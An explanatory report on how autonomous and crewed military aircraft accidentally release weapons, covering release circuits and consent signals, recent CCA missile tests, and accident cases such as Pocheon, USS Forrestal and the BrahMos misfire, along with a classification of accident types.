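# Accidental weapons release by autonomous aircraft over populated areas: failure modes and safeguards

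## How an aircraft releases a weapon, and what autonomy changes

An autonomous aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft whose software flies it and carries out tasks without continuous human piloting. Air forces have armed remotely piloted drones since the early 2000s, but a person on the ground steers those drones and fires their weapons. The newer autonomous aircraft are jets built to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the person in charge assigns them tasks. Between December 2025 and November 2026, jets of this kind from Turkey, Australia and the United States fired live air-to-air missiles in tests. The American jets are part of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, under which the US Air Force plans to buy hundreds.

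Any aircraft that carries weapons can release one by accident. A fault can drop a bomb without an order, or a crew can release a weapon intentionally but bad data can send it to the wrong place. Either accident can kill people if it happens over a town instead of a test range. Almost every safeguard adds a condition to one of the steps in a normal weapon release.

### From loaded weapon to live warhead

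Engineers call anything that hangs on an aircraft a "store", a word that covers bombs and missiles and also fuel tanks and sensor pods. On a crewed fighter the release of one weapon goes roughly like this, though the order of the middle steps varies with the weapon:

1. Crews load the mission data: the route, the target, and a record of which store hangs at which station.
2. The pilot selects a weapon. The stores management system, the computer that controls everything on the racks, powers it up, checks its status and passes it data such as its current position.
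3. The pilot sets master arm, the switch that allows power to reach the release circuits.
4. The pilot presses the trigger or release button, and the aircraft gives release consent, an electrical signal that permits the weapon to obey dangerous commands.
5. The stores management system sends the firing signal, either to the rack that holds the weapon or to the weapon itself.
6. The weapon leaves. A rack opens its hooks and pushes the weapon clear, or a missile on a rail lights its rocket motor and slides off.
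7. The weapon gets far enough away not to strike or damage the aircraft, which engineers call safe separation.
8. The fuze arms, and only then can the warhead explode.

Under *MIL-STD-2088B*, the US military standard for bomb racks, the firing signal is a 28-volt current that needs to last no more than 50 milliseconds. In racks that use an explosive cartridge, the current sets off the cartridge, the supports open, and pistons push the weapon away. A brief pulse of ordinary aircraft current on the right wire can therefore release a bomb, and most of the other release equipment is there to keep current off that wire until someone intends to release the weapon.

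Only some of the steps can be undone. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1760 Application Guidelines* (1991) use the term "irreversible commit" for any process that permanently changes the state of the weapon short of its actual departure, such as igniting a missile's single-use internal battery. After that point, the weapon either leaves cleanly or hangs fire, meaning it stays stuck on the aircraft.

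The word "armed" causes a good deal of confusion because engineers use it for at least four different conditions. In the 1991 guidelines, arming means preparing a store for use from a safe condition. It happens only when the aircrew positively request it, and it does not include any irreversible step. Bomb racks also have a safety interlock that blocks release both electrically and mechanically. Under *MIL-STD-2088B*, the interlock is armed once both blocks are removed.

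| Where the word applies | What "armed" means there | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (master arm) | Power can reach the release circuits | The pilot's switch |
| Weapon | It has left its safe condition, and can still go back | The aircraft, at the aircrew's request |
| Rack | Nothing in the rack blocks the hooks from opening | A drive in the rack, on the aircraft's command |
| Fuze | The warhead can explode | The fuze, normally after release |

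People most often confuse master arm with fuze arming, though the two are at opposite ends of the sequence. An aircraft with master arm on still carries warheads that cannot explode. A rack failure can release a bomb even when master arm is off, but the fuze should then stay safe. SAE International's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012) supports this by giving the fuze a way to monitor whether the release was intentional. If that works, a weapon that comes loose lands without exploding, but it can still be heavy, since some of the racks in question carry two weapons of the 1,000-pound class.

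### The connector and its consent line

A cable connects the aircraft to the weapon. On American aircraft, a standard called MIL-STD-1760 defines the cable's connector and signals so that one weapon can be carried on many types of aircraft. Before the standard, each new weapon tended to need its own wiring. The U.S. Air Force's *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (1987), written by engineers at the contractor LTV, gives the fullest plain account of the reasoning behind the standard.

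The connector carries electrical power, a two-channel digital data bus for commands and status reports, lines for video, radio and audio signals, and a few "discretes", which are single wires with two states. One pair of discretes, the interlock, forms a loop through the weapon, which lets the aircraft detect whether the plug is in. The LTV engineers warned designers not to treat a broken loop as proof that the weapon has gone, because a weapon can stay on its hooks with its plug out. Another set of wires gives each weapon an address between 0 and 30, with a check bit, so that a command for one station does not reach the weapon at the next.

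Release consent has its own wire, separate from the data bus that carries the aircraft's commands as digital messages. A digital message can be wrong, either because a program composed it in error or because interference corrupted it. The weapon therefore carries out a safety-critical command only if it arrives on the bus while the consent wire is in its "enable" state, a condition that no message can satisfy. The U.S. Air Force design guide stresses that consent "is not a firing signal". The weapon may not start any action in response to the change to "enable", which only makes it ready to carry out safety-critical commands.

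The aircraft can also withdraw consent. It must enable the wire at least 20 milliseconds before it sends a dangerous command, and it must withdraw consent at least 20 milliseconds before the weapon has to stop obeying such commands. In the "inhibit" state, the aircraft ties the wire to ground, which keeps interference from pushing it above 1.5 volts. Designers must also isolate the consent wires of different stations from one another, so that a short circuit at one station does not give consent at its neighbour.

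This wire guarantees less than its name suggests, because the standard does not list the commands that need consent. The engineers who integrate a particular weapon with a particular aircraft choose them. LTV expected them to include firing commands to rail-launched missiles, ejection commands to racks that hold several stores, and any irreversible command, but the standard does not require this.

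A further gap arises when a bomb hangs directly on the aircraft's own rack. The stores management system then sends the order to open the hooks to the rack, and the order need not pass through the bomb's connector. Consent governs what the bomb may do to itself but does not hold the hooks shut. Master arm and the interlock in the rack do that. *MIL-STD-2088B* requires the rack's drive to let the interlock return to safe when the intent to release disappears or the rack loses power.

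Jettison deliberately bypasses much of this process. A crew in trouble may need to shed its stores quickly, unarmed, to save the aircraft, and the jettison signals do not normally cross the MIL-STD-1760 connector. The bomb-rack standard requires emergency jettison to open all the latches in under half a second, and if the buyer requests it, an override defeats the safety interlock. For people below, the only difference between a jettisoned bomb and one released normally is that the jettisoned bomb's fuze should be safe.

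The U.S. Air Force's *System Performance Specification* (1998) for two computer-controlled bomb racks, the BRU-55/A and the BRU-57/A, gives some idea of how reliable the hardware has to be. Each rack carries two guided weapons under an F-16 or F/A-18. The specification ties the consent signal at each weapon to the aircraft's own consent signal in hardware, so that the rack's processor cannot grant consent by itself. The rack must also refuse any safety-critical function when it detects an error in the aircraft's messages. Its resistance to inadvertent arm and release must be at least 0.9999 per mission, which allows at most one event in 10,000 missions. Even this small risk adds up across a large fleet. If 500 aircraft each flew one mission a day with a rack that only just met the requirement, there would be an average of one event every twenty days. Real racks may do far better than the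 minimum, and no published figure ties the new uncrewed jets to this requirement.

### Where the software comes in

Software has been part of the release sequence for decades, in the stores management system. Autonomy adds more software at earlier steps, where people used to make the choices.

Autonomy begins with software flying the aircraft. Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A CCA, told reporters that the jet flew semi-autonomously on its first flight on 31 October 2025, without a remote pilot, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). The flight software therefore determines the aircraft's position, speed and orientation at release. These determine whether a guided bomb can reach its target and, together with the wind, where an unguided bomb lands.

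The next task, planning, falls to a layer of software that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* calls "mission autonomy". It takes basic directions from a pilot and works out the complex actions needed to follow them. Shield AI is developing it for the YFQ-44A and Collins Aerospace for the YFQ-42A, the General Atomics design. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Shield AI's software had flown CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. When a pilot tells such an aircraft to cover an area of sky, the software chooses the route and therefore which people the aircraft flies over.

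The aircraft attacks a "track", a running estimate of where an object is and where it is heading. According to Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the company's Lattice software received a target track in the July test, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. Shushnar described the shot as "beyond-line-of-sight". If the track is wrong in such a shot, the operator may have only other data from the same network to check it against.

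The release command is the delicate part because software can either pass on a human command or generate one when certain conditions hold. The Air Force promises that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon from a CCA. But General Dale White, who manages the programme, also said of the tests that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible. Together they suggest that a person gives one instruction and software then performs most of steps 2 to 5, presumably including the step that puts a voltage on the consent wire.

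Much depends on how the builders have wired that step, which public accounts don't describe. The consent line is useful because it is independent of the computer that writes the messages. If one program both composes the firing command and switches the consent line, a single error in that program can satisfy both conditions. The line then adds protection against electrical faults and corrupted messages, but not against the program itself. If separate hardware controls the line and responds only to the operator's instruction, most of the original protection remains. A CCA could have either design, and its test shots would look the same.

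### The empty cockpit

On a crewed fighter, the pilot operates the master arm switch by hand. Leaving it off can interrupt the release circuit regardless of what the mission software is doing. An aircraft without a cockpit needs a substitute, either a relay that a computer operates or a value in memory that changes when a radio message arrives. Designers can still add a hardware block, such as one that ground crew remove before flight, but nobody can put it back during flight.

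Removing the pilot from the aircraft also removes someone who can see that an area mapped as desert is a town, or that a weapon has failed to leave its rail. A remote operator has only what the sensors collect and the data link carries. *MIL-STD-2088B* requires each rack to show the position of its safety interlock on an indicator visible from 15 feet, which helps only the ground crew.

The pilot is also a last chance to stop a release, by declining to go on if something looks wrong in the seconds or minutes beforehand. No human can react within 20 milliseconds, so the pilot cannot intervene once the firing signal has gone. The 1991 guidelines defined arming as the result of a positive request "from the aircrew to the aircraft", which assumed that the crew was on board. In a CCA, both the request and any decision to cancel it must cross a radio link. An empty cockpit does remove one source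 of accidents, since pilots sometimes press the wrong button, but it also increases reliance on the remaining safeguards.

### The tests so far

Both American types have gone through the same stages. On 23 February 2026 the Air Force published the first photograph of a YFQ-44A carrying an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile (The Aviationist, *Here’s Our First Look At The YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone*, 2026). Engineers used captive-carry flights, in which the missile stays on the aircraft, to measure how the jet handled with the weapon aboard and to prepare for safe separation, though such flights can only supply data for predicting how the missile will separate. The next stage tested the data link between aircraft and weapon by checking in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire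 test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

The live shot followed, and the Air Force announced it on 15 July 2026. The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and fired an AIM-120 from under its wing at a "digital target" in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Because the target existed only as data, there was no wrong aircraft to hit. The shot was therefore a fair test of the chain from instruction to separation, but a weak test of whether the system can tell the right aircraft from the wrong one. The desert was a good location because the missile still had to come down.

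The YFQ-42A was some months behind. As of mid-July, nobody outside the programme had seen it carry a munition. In November it fired an AIM-120 over the China Lake range, also in California and at a digital target (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The Air Force announced the shot on 30 November. An internal bay complicates the release sequence because the doors have to open first and the missile has to clear the structure around it.

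Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from uncrewed aircraft at physical targets. In December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma launched two Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a target drone. Later that month, the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat and hit a jet-powered target drone, as Trevithick recounts.

The two American shots took place over ranges where a stray missile would have landed on sand. The Air Force ordered both types into production in June 2026, before the YFQ-42A had fired any weapon, and plans to field the first of them before the end of the decade. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, puts the planned purchase at 500 or more aircraft by 2032. In service, these jets will need to fly with live weapons from ordinary bases, and some of those flights will probably pass over populated areas.

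## What counts as an accidental release

A release is accidental when nobody in charge of the aircraft intended its result. Jettisoning bombs to save a failing aircraft is not accidental, and neither is an attack by a commander who accepts a known risk to bystanders. Accidental releases include a bomb falling off a faulty rack and a missile hitting the wrong aircraft. These can do the same harm on the ground, but the failures start at different points in the release sequence, so a safeguard against one will often not prevent the other.

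### Five kinds of accident

Four questions, taken in order, sort most cases:

1. Did a person or the mission software command the release? If neither did, it was an uncommanded release.
2. Did the person in charge mean a live weapon to leave the aircraft? If not, it was a command given in error.
3. Did the weapon go where that person expected? If wrong data sent it elsewhere, it was a misdirected release. If the weapon itself broke down on the way, it was a weapon failure after an intended release.
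4. Was the object at that place what the person took it for? If not, it was an intended shot at a mistaken target.

| Kind | Where the sequence breaks | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommanded release | At the firing signal or in the rack | Master arm and the rack's interlock; a fuze that stays safe limits the harm |
| Command given in error | At the trigger, or in the software that replaces it | Master arm left off; a second person who must agree; a block on release in that area |
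| Misdirected release | In the mission data, sometimes a day earlier | An independent check of the coordinates; a block on release in that area |
| Intended shot at a mistaken target | In the track, before anyone selects a weapon | A second, independent means of identification |
| Weapon failure after an intended release | After the weapon has left | A release point from which a failed weapon falls on empty ground; a self-destruct device, if the weapon has one |

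An uncommanded release is the only kind in which the aircraft's release equipment acts without an order, for example because stray current reaches a rack. In the other four kinds in the table, the equipment can work exactly as designed, so a rack that never failed would prevent uncommanded releases but almost none of the others.

The fuze also protects against only some accidental releases. It should keep the warhead from arming after an uncommanded release. But when a pilot presses the trigger by mistake, the aircraft follows the normal release steps and sends the normal signals. The fuze can't distinguish this from an intended release, so the warhead arms. Bombs dropped on the wrong village and missiles fired at the wrong aircraft arm for the same reason.

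### Pocheon, 6 March 2025

The best-documented recent case of a misdirected release happened in South Korea. During a live-fire drill with US forces, two KF-16 fighters dropped eight 500-pound bombs outside their training range, in and around a village in Pocheon, about 40 kilometres north of Seoul. The Korea Times (2025) reported that three of the bombs fell inside an army base.

The error was made the day before, when the lead pilot read the coordinates aloud and the second pilot typed them into the planning computer. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Fire Incident Confirmed as Human Error*, one part of the target's latitude was entered so that it began with 00 instead of 05. If those digits are minutes of latitude, as the format suggests, the error moved the target about nine kilometres south. The air force could not tell whether the lead pilot had misread the number or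 the second pilot had misheard it.

The planning computer automatically calculates an altitude for the target, and its value did not match the training plan. The Asia Business Daily's *Air Force Friendly Fire Incident* reports that, according to military investigators, the pilots overwrote this value with the plan's figure of 2,035 feet. In hindsight, the mismatch was probably a sign that the computer had the wrong location, but the pilots treated it as an altitude error and made the plan look consistent again.

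On the morning of the flight, the wrong coordinates were saved to the data cartridge that carries the plan to the lead jet. A device error stopped the same data from saving to the second jet's cartridge, so its pilot entered the correct coordinates by hand. The two aircraft took off in formation to strike one target simultaneously, but their computers held different targets and nobody compared them.

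According to The Korea Times' *Air Force reaffirms pilot error in fighter jet bombing interim probe*, the lead pilot had three chances to catch the mistake. He should have confirmed the target when the coordinates went into the planning computer, at the aircraft after the cartridge was inserted, and by eye before release. In the air he noticed that the view differed from the rehearsal, but he was short of time and trusted the display. He told the troops directing the strike from the ground that he had seen the target, although he had not, and they gave final approval. The second pilot was focused on holding formation and dropped his bombs when the leader did.

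Both pilots meant to release live bombs, and both had permission, so master arm, consent and the racks' interlocks did not prevent the release. The approval from the ground added very little protection because it relied on the lead pilot's report, and he was relying on a display that had the wrong coordinates. A single typing error therefore passed several checks that had seemed separate.

The second jet is the more troubling case for designers of uncrewed wingmen, because it had the correct coordinates and still bombed the wrong place. Its pilot released on the leader's cue instead of his own computer's. A CCA instructed to release on its leader's signal would have done the same. Comparing the two jets' coordinates would have exposed the error at any time after the second pilot entered his. The South Korean air force afterwards ordered formations to make that comparison before the final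 attack, and assigned a ground controller to check the target coordinates of live-fire flights.

Published injury counts for Pocheon range from 7 to 52, mostly because they come from different stages of the count. The first news reports gave seven or eight. The defence ministry counted 15 people on the day and 29 the next day, of whom 15 were civilians and 14 were soldiers. The higher figure included people with ear damage, migraines and anxiety, according to The Standard's *South Korea says number injured in fighter jet misfire rises to 29*. After that, the number of soldiers stayed at 14 in the city's tallies while more civilians came forward. By 11 March the city had counted 24 civilians and a total of 38, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pocheon City Provides Emergency Support of 1 Million Won Per Resident*. A week later it had counted 38 civilians and a total of 52, so 38 appears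 both as a total and as a civilian count. (A total of 31 from 10 March fits less well, since it leaves only 12 soldiers.) The figure of 52 comes from the most complete survey, which The Asia Business Daily's *Pocheon City, 38 Civilians Injured and 251 Livestock Dead* describes. The survey lists two civilians with serious injuries and 196 damaged buildings, two of them destroyed.

### Russian glide bombs

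Pocheon shows how an accident happens but not how often. For frequency, the Russian air force's war against Ukraine provides a rough public count. Its aircraft drop Soviet-era bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance, which glide far enough for the crew to release them from over Russian-held land. Some never reach Ukrainian positions. Astra, an independent Russian news outlet, counts the ones that come down on Russian territory or in occupied Ukraine, and the UK Ministry of Defence has repeated its figures: 165 in 2024, 143 in 2025 and at least 25 in 2026 by 3 June, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. (Some reports give 143 for 2026 as well, but that is the total for 2025.)

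The ministry also put Russian launches at 180 to 250 glide bombs a day, depending on the weather, or 66,000 to 91,000 a year. With 143 accidents, that is 1.6 to 2.2 per 1,000 launches. The 1998 American bomb-rack specification allows at most one inadvertent arming and release in 10,000 missions. The Russian rate is roughly twenty times that, but the comparison is loose because the Russian figure is per launch, while the American limit is per mission and covers only faults in the rack.

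Two per 1,000 is a crude minimum because it divides 143 accidents from 2025 by a launch figure from June 2026. Launches have risen sharply since 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Crew fatigue, poor training, dead Russians* (2026), so the accidents probably came from fewer launches, which would make the true rate higher.

The count is also too low, because Astra can only include bombs that somebody finds and reports, and a bomb buried in a forest may go unnoticed for years. Officials are reluctant to help with the count. When an explosion shook Belgorod in December 2025, the regional governor spoke of an "unidentified munition", while a local outlet attributed the explosion to a Russian aircraft (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Debris ‘rains down’ on Belgorod as Russian aircraft accidentally bombs city*, 2025). The count excludes bombs that fall short on the Ukrainian side of the front.

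The 2026 figures warrant even more caution. Astra had counted 24 bombs by March, according to Kyiv Post's *At Least 24 Bomb Mishaps in 2026* (2026), but only 25 by early June. A drop from about two accidents a week to almost none is unusual for an air force launching some 200 bombs a day. The Russians may have fixed something in the spring, or Astra may have lost its sources. Until the cause is known, the apparent 2026 rate of below 1 per 1,000 is poor evidence of improvement.

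The total also mixes several kinds of accident. British officials blame poor arming procedures by ground crews and poor execution by aircrew, and attribute both to fatigue and weak training. Astra blames the guidance kits. A bomb that falls from a badly prepared rack is an uncommanded release, one that a tired crew drops with the wrong settings is misdirected, and one whose guidance fails after a correct drop is a weapon failure. The wreckage can look similar in each case, and no public breakdown exists. Engineers would need one to halve the total, since better interlocks would not fix faulty guidance kits.

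The distinction makes no difference to people on the ground. On 16 May 2026 a glide bomb hit a house in the Belgorod region and killed one person. In March another landed on a railway line without exploding, and a passenger train derailed on the damaged track, injuring a 75-year-old woman. Long-range weapons add to this danger because aircraft can release them from far behind the front, and many of those that fail then land on the towns below, where people on the aircraft's own side live, rather than near the target.

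### Two cases near the boundaries

On 7 August 2018, a Spanish Eurofighter on NATO air-policing duty in the Baltic launched a live AIM-120 during an exercise over Estonia. The jet was at about 6,000 metres, and the missile probably came down in or near a bog some 100 kilometres to the north, according to ERR News' *Defence ministry ends Spanish missile investigation, pilot error to blame* (2019). Searchers never found it. Since nobody had meant to launch a missile, this could have been an uncommanded release.

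The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Estonia concludes its investigation of AMRAAM air-to-air missile incident last year* (2019) attributes the launch to the pilot's failure to follow safety rules and reports no systematic error. According to Estonian World's *Minimum penalty for the Spanish pilot who fired a missile*, the Spanish air force also found negligence, but it cited unspecified "mitigating factors" and imposed its minimum penalty. On these findings, the pilot gave the launch command in error.

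Neither finding explains what the pilot thought he was doing. Soon after the launch, *Spanish Eurofighter Performs Unauthorized Missile Launch During NATO Exercise* (Molenda, 2018) pointed to the Eurofighter's "visual mode", which lets a pilot fire with fewer verification steps in a close fight. Investigators were then checking whether the pilot had engaged it by mistake, but the published conclusions do not confirm that he did. If he had, the launch would still count as a command given in error, but calling it "pilot error" would leave out the mode's role. Having fewer checks makes a slip more likely to end in a launch, and retraining one pilot would not change the mode.

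An older British accident shows more clearly how a pilot can press the trigger intentionally and still launch by mistake. In May 1982, a Royal Air Force Phantom in West Germany intercepted a friendly Jaguar for practice, and the crew took what they thought was a simulated shot. Their aircraft carried live missiles because it was also on alert duty. The master arm switch should have been secured in the safe position but was not, and the controller guiding the Phantom did not know that it was armed. The missile destroyed the Jaguar, whose pilot ejected. The crew meant to press the trigger but not to launch anything, which is why the second question in the list is about the weapon leaving the aircraft, not about the trigger.

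The same confusion can occur with autonomous aircraft. The American CCA tests paired a real missile with a simulated target. Exercises for crews and software will presumably also include the reverse, with simulated missiles fired at real aircraft. A setting in the system has to distinguish the two kinds of exercise, and it needs as much protection as the firing circuit.

The loss of a US Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 raises a different problem. US Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", and a full investigation is under way. Iran's armed forces said that another F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, but an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It is also unclear whether anything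 hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

"Incorrect targeting" could describe at least three kinds of accident. If the other crew mistook the F-16's track for an Iranian drone, they intentionally fired at the wrong target. If they selected a real drone but the system gave the missile the wrong track, the shot was misdirected. If the missile had the right track but its seeker switched to the F-16 in flight, the weapon failed after an intentional release. The first calls for fixes to identification, the second to data handling and the third to the missile itself, so the distinction will matter once investigators have enough evidence to classify the accident.

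Mistaken identity is the most familiar of the three. Slayton recalls that friendly fire brought down three American F-15s early in the same war, and that the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024 while trying to intercept missiles. Because the weapon goes where the crew sent it, they may believe the shot succeeded until someone reports a missing aircraft, whereas they would recognize a misdirected release as soon as they learned where the weapon had gone.

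### When software outputs "release"

In all of these cases, a person had a definite intention and the outcome differed from it. Classifying a release is harder when software makes some of the choices, and hardest when the software has a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from rules engineers wrote.

Suppose a pilot orders an autonomous jet to engage hostile drones in a block of airspace. A learned component scores how likely each track is to be a hostile drone, and the mission software may fire at any track that scores above 0.95. An unusually shaped light aircraft strays into the block. The training data contained nothing like it, the component scores it 0.97, and the jet fires. No wire shorted, no message was corrupted, and engineers who replay the same inputs get the same score.

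No part stopped working, so this was not a malfunction. The calculation that produced the wrong score also produces the right ones, and a technician who took the jet apart would find nothing to replace. It was not the aircraft's decision either. A person who decides to fire can explain what they took the target to be and answer for the choice, but the component only turned sensor data into a number. People decided what to train it on, where to set the threshold and which airspace to send it to, and none of them decided to shoot at a light aircraft.

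It is more useful to ask whether the system broke its specification, the written statement of what it must do, and whether it did what the people in charge intended. A rack that opens without a signal fails on both counts. Pocheon fails only on intention, because the bombs went where the lead aircraft's computer directed them, which could happen without any rack or fuze breaking a requirement. An aircraft can also break its specification and still do what everyone wanted, for instance by releasing a little late but hitting the target. Nobody calls that an accident, though engineers should treat it as a warning.

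Whether firing at the light aircraft counts as a failure against specification depends on how the specification is written. The shot violates a requirement that the component never score a civilian aircraft as hostile, but meeting that requirement may be impossible. A more realistic specification might require correct answers on 99 per cent of a test set. The component can meet that requirement and still fire at the light aircraft, because a 99 per cent average allows some errors. A third specification might limit the component to conditions that resemble its training data. In that case the failure lies with whatever let it operate outside those conditions, whether that was a missing monitor or an operator who did not know the limits.

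The choice affects how engineers respond to a failure. If the system violated its specification, they find the defect and make the system comply again. If it met the specification but its behavior was not what its designers intended, the specification itself needs to change, and until it does, every aircraft in the fleet will treat the next such light aircraft the same way. A gap in the training data endangers every jet that runs the same software, on the same day if the same situation arises, whereas a worn relay endangers only one jet.

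Accidents have to be classified by intention first, because otherwise a developer could reduce the count by loosening the specification. By this standard, the light aircraft case is an intended shot at a mistaken target, because the pilot wanted the jet to engage drones and the software picked the wrong object. If the same software had released a weapon when the pilot had ordered only a patrol, that would be a command given in error. Neither would be an uncommanded release, since the mission software issued a command. Interlocks that respond only to electrical faults would not have stopped either release.

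This approach is weak because intentions can be vague. A pilot who tells a jet to "defend this area" may never have thought about light aircraft, balloons or a damaged friendly fighter returning without its radio. Investigators then have to ask what the pilot would have said about such a case beforehand, and an honest answer may be hard to get after a death. The Air Force's phrase for the CCA tests is "within pilot-defined parameters", and a light aircraft may fall inside those parameters even though no pilot would have agreed to shoot at it. If the parameters are the only record of the pilot's intention, an inquiry could find that the jet followed its instructions.

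## Release without a command, and the safeguards against it

A device that blocks release until a real order arrives will prevent an uncommanded release, provided the device works and nobody has removed it.

### Where the energy comes from

A bomb rack or rocket motor responds the same way to a pulse of current whether the pulse comes from a trigger or a damaged cable.

The simplest cause of release without a command is stray voltage, which occurs when a surge or short circuit puts power on a wire that should have none. A sneak circuit, a current path that the designers did not intend, is harder to find because every part of it may be in working order. It may exist only while switches are in a certain combination. If two circuits share a ground wire and someone unplugs it, current from one may drain through the other and close a relay there.

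Inserting a connector at an angle can bend a pin until it touches its neighbour. If one pin carries power and the other leads to the igniter, the weapon may fire as soon as someone switches the aircraft on. Engineers look for such pairs by working out what would happen if each pin touched those around it. At the design stage, they can easily move the two pins apart. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) gives this "bent pin analysis" as an example of the methods developers should describe to weapon safety boards. Bent pins and sneak circuits also have their own headings in the Test Resource Management Center's *319 25 FTS Commonality*, a standard for systems that end the flight of a runaway vehicle on a test range.

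Some releases need no electricity, so a switch in the firing circuit cannot prevent them. A blow can jolt a rack's hooks open, and heat can ignite a rocket motor. In January 1969, the hot exhaust of a badly placed aircraft starter ignited a rocket on the carrier USS Enterprise, and the explosions that followed killed 28 people, as Cox recounts in *H-008-6* (2017), a US Navy history.

### USS Forrestal, 1967

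A rocket of the same type, the Zuni, had already set fire to the carrier USS Forrestal off Vietnam on 29 July 1967. More than 20 fuelled and armed aircraft stood close together at the rear of the deck, waiting to launch. When the pilot of an F-4 Phantom switched from external to internal power, a Zuni fired from a pod under the wing, crossed the deck and burst the fuel tank of an attack jet. The fire and the bombs it set off killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft.

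Cox attributes the launch to "multiple electrical malfunctions", and the Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* attributes it to a power surge. The Navy's final report gave a stray electrical signal as the cause, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)*. These descriptions are compatible, because the change of power supply probably put a brief voltage on a wire that led to the rocket.

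Two barriers should have stopped that voltage. The instructions told crews to plug in the cable between the rack and the rocket pod only just before takeoff. Crews also had to leave a safety pin in the firing mechanism to block the current until seconds before launch. According to The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier*, Forrestal's deck crews had taken to connecting the cable and removing the pins early. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that on that morning one man connected the cable and pulled the pin before the Phantom's engines had started. The pilot, already in the cockpit, did not know that the pin was out.

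Either barrier alone would have stopped the surge, and an electrical fault in the cable could not have pulled out the pin. But the same crew removed both barriers under the same pressure to launch on time.

The Naval Safety Command's list of causes suggests that the trouble began above the level of the individual sailor, with flaws in the launcher's design, waivers under time pressure, and procedural changes made with too little involvement from the chain of command. The board of investigation, which Cox quotes, also found poor and outdated documentation "at all levels of command". The Command nevertheless draws the lesson that one sailor's failure to follow procedure can defeat a robust system of controls. Designers should expect that a crew who must pull pins by hand on two dozen jets in the last seconds before launch will sooner or later pull some early.

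The rocket's impact then knocked loose at least one 1,000-pound bomb, and probably two, which fell into the burning fuel. The firefighters had trained with a newer type of bomb and expected to have about ten minutes before one could explode. These bombs were over a decade old, and one exploded after 94 seconds. A safe fuze could not prevent this, because the heat set off the explosive directly.

### A bird strike over Florida, 2019

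On 1 July 2019, an A-10 attack jet from Moody Air Force Base in Georgia hit a bird during a training flight and dropped three practice bombs over northern Florida. The bombs were BDU-33s, which weigh 25 pounds, carry only a small pyrotechnic charge and simulate 500-pound bombs. The base's *Moody A-10 dropped object reported* puts the likely impact area near Suwannee Springs, about two kilometres west of a highway. The base had no reports of injuries or damage.

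The base attributed the release to the bird strike without explaining how the strike caused it, and Gizmodo Australia described the mechanism as unknown. The bird may have hit the rack or damaged its wiring, or the jolt may have made the pilot press something, which would make the release a command given in error. Engineers would need to know which happened, because the fix could be a stronger rack, better-protected wiring or a guarded switch. An uncrewed jet has no pilot aboard to press a switch by accident, but a bird could still hit its racks or wiring.

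### The missile that flew into Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan from a ground launcher, not an aircraft. It came down near the town of Mian Channu. Pakistani officials said that it was unarmed and had flown 124 kilometres inside their country. It damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) adds that several civilian flights were passing close to its path. The missile appears to have had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it after launch.

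India first blamed a technical malfunction and later human error. The Indian Air Force gave more detail when one of three dismissed officers took the matter to the Delhi High Court. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the missile's "combat connectors" had stayed attached to a junction box. The commander of the road convoy due to take the launcher to an inspection should have made sure crews disconnected them before departure.

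The same inquiry also found that the launcher's commander had committed an "unsafe act of launching". The rest of the crew knew that the missile's connectors were attached and did not intervene. The dismissed officer alleged that two others had overridden on-screen warnings, including a conspicuous red one about the danger of firing a live weapon, as The Economic Times also reported. The Air Force rejected the allegations against the more senior of the two for lack of evidence.

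Based on these findings, the launch was probably commanded in error. The connectors were the safeguard against such an error, since with them unplugged, nothing the commander did inside the launcher should have reached the missile. The official account calls for some caution. India had agreed in January 2022 to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that this gave the government a financial reason to prefer human error to a technical fault as the explanation.

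### Several conditions and a dead circuit

As a first protection against stray energy, the release circuit should be unpowered and its wires grounded whenever it is not in use. Its locks should be held shut by springs or solid metal, because a lock that needed power to stay shut would open in the kind of electrical failure it was meant to guard against. Each condition for release then takes a deliberate act to create and lapses when that act stops.

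A weapon should release only when master arm, the rack's interlock, consent and the firing signal are all in place. Engineers call a fault that could defeat all of these conditions at once a single-point failure.

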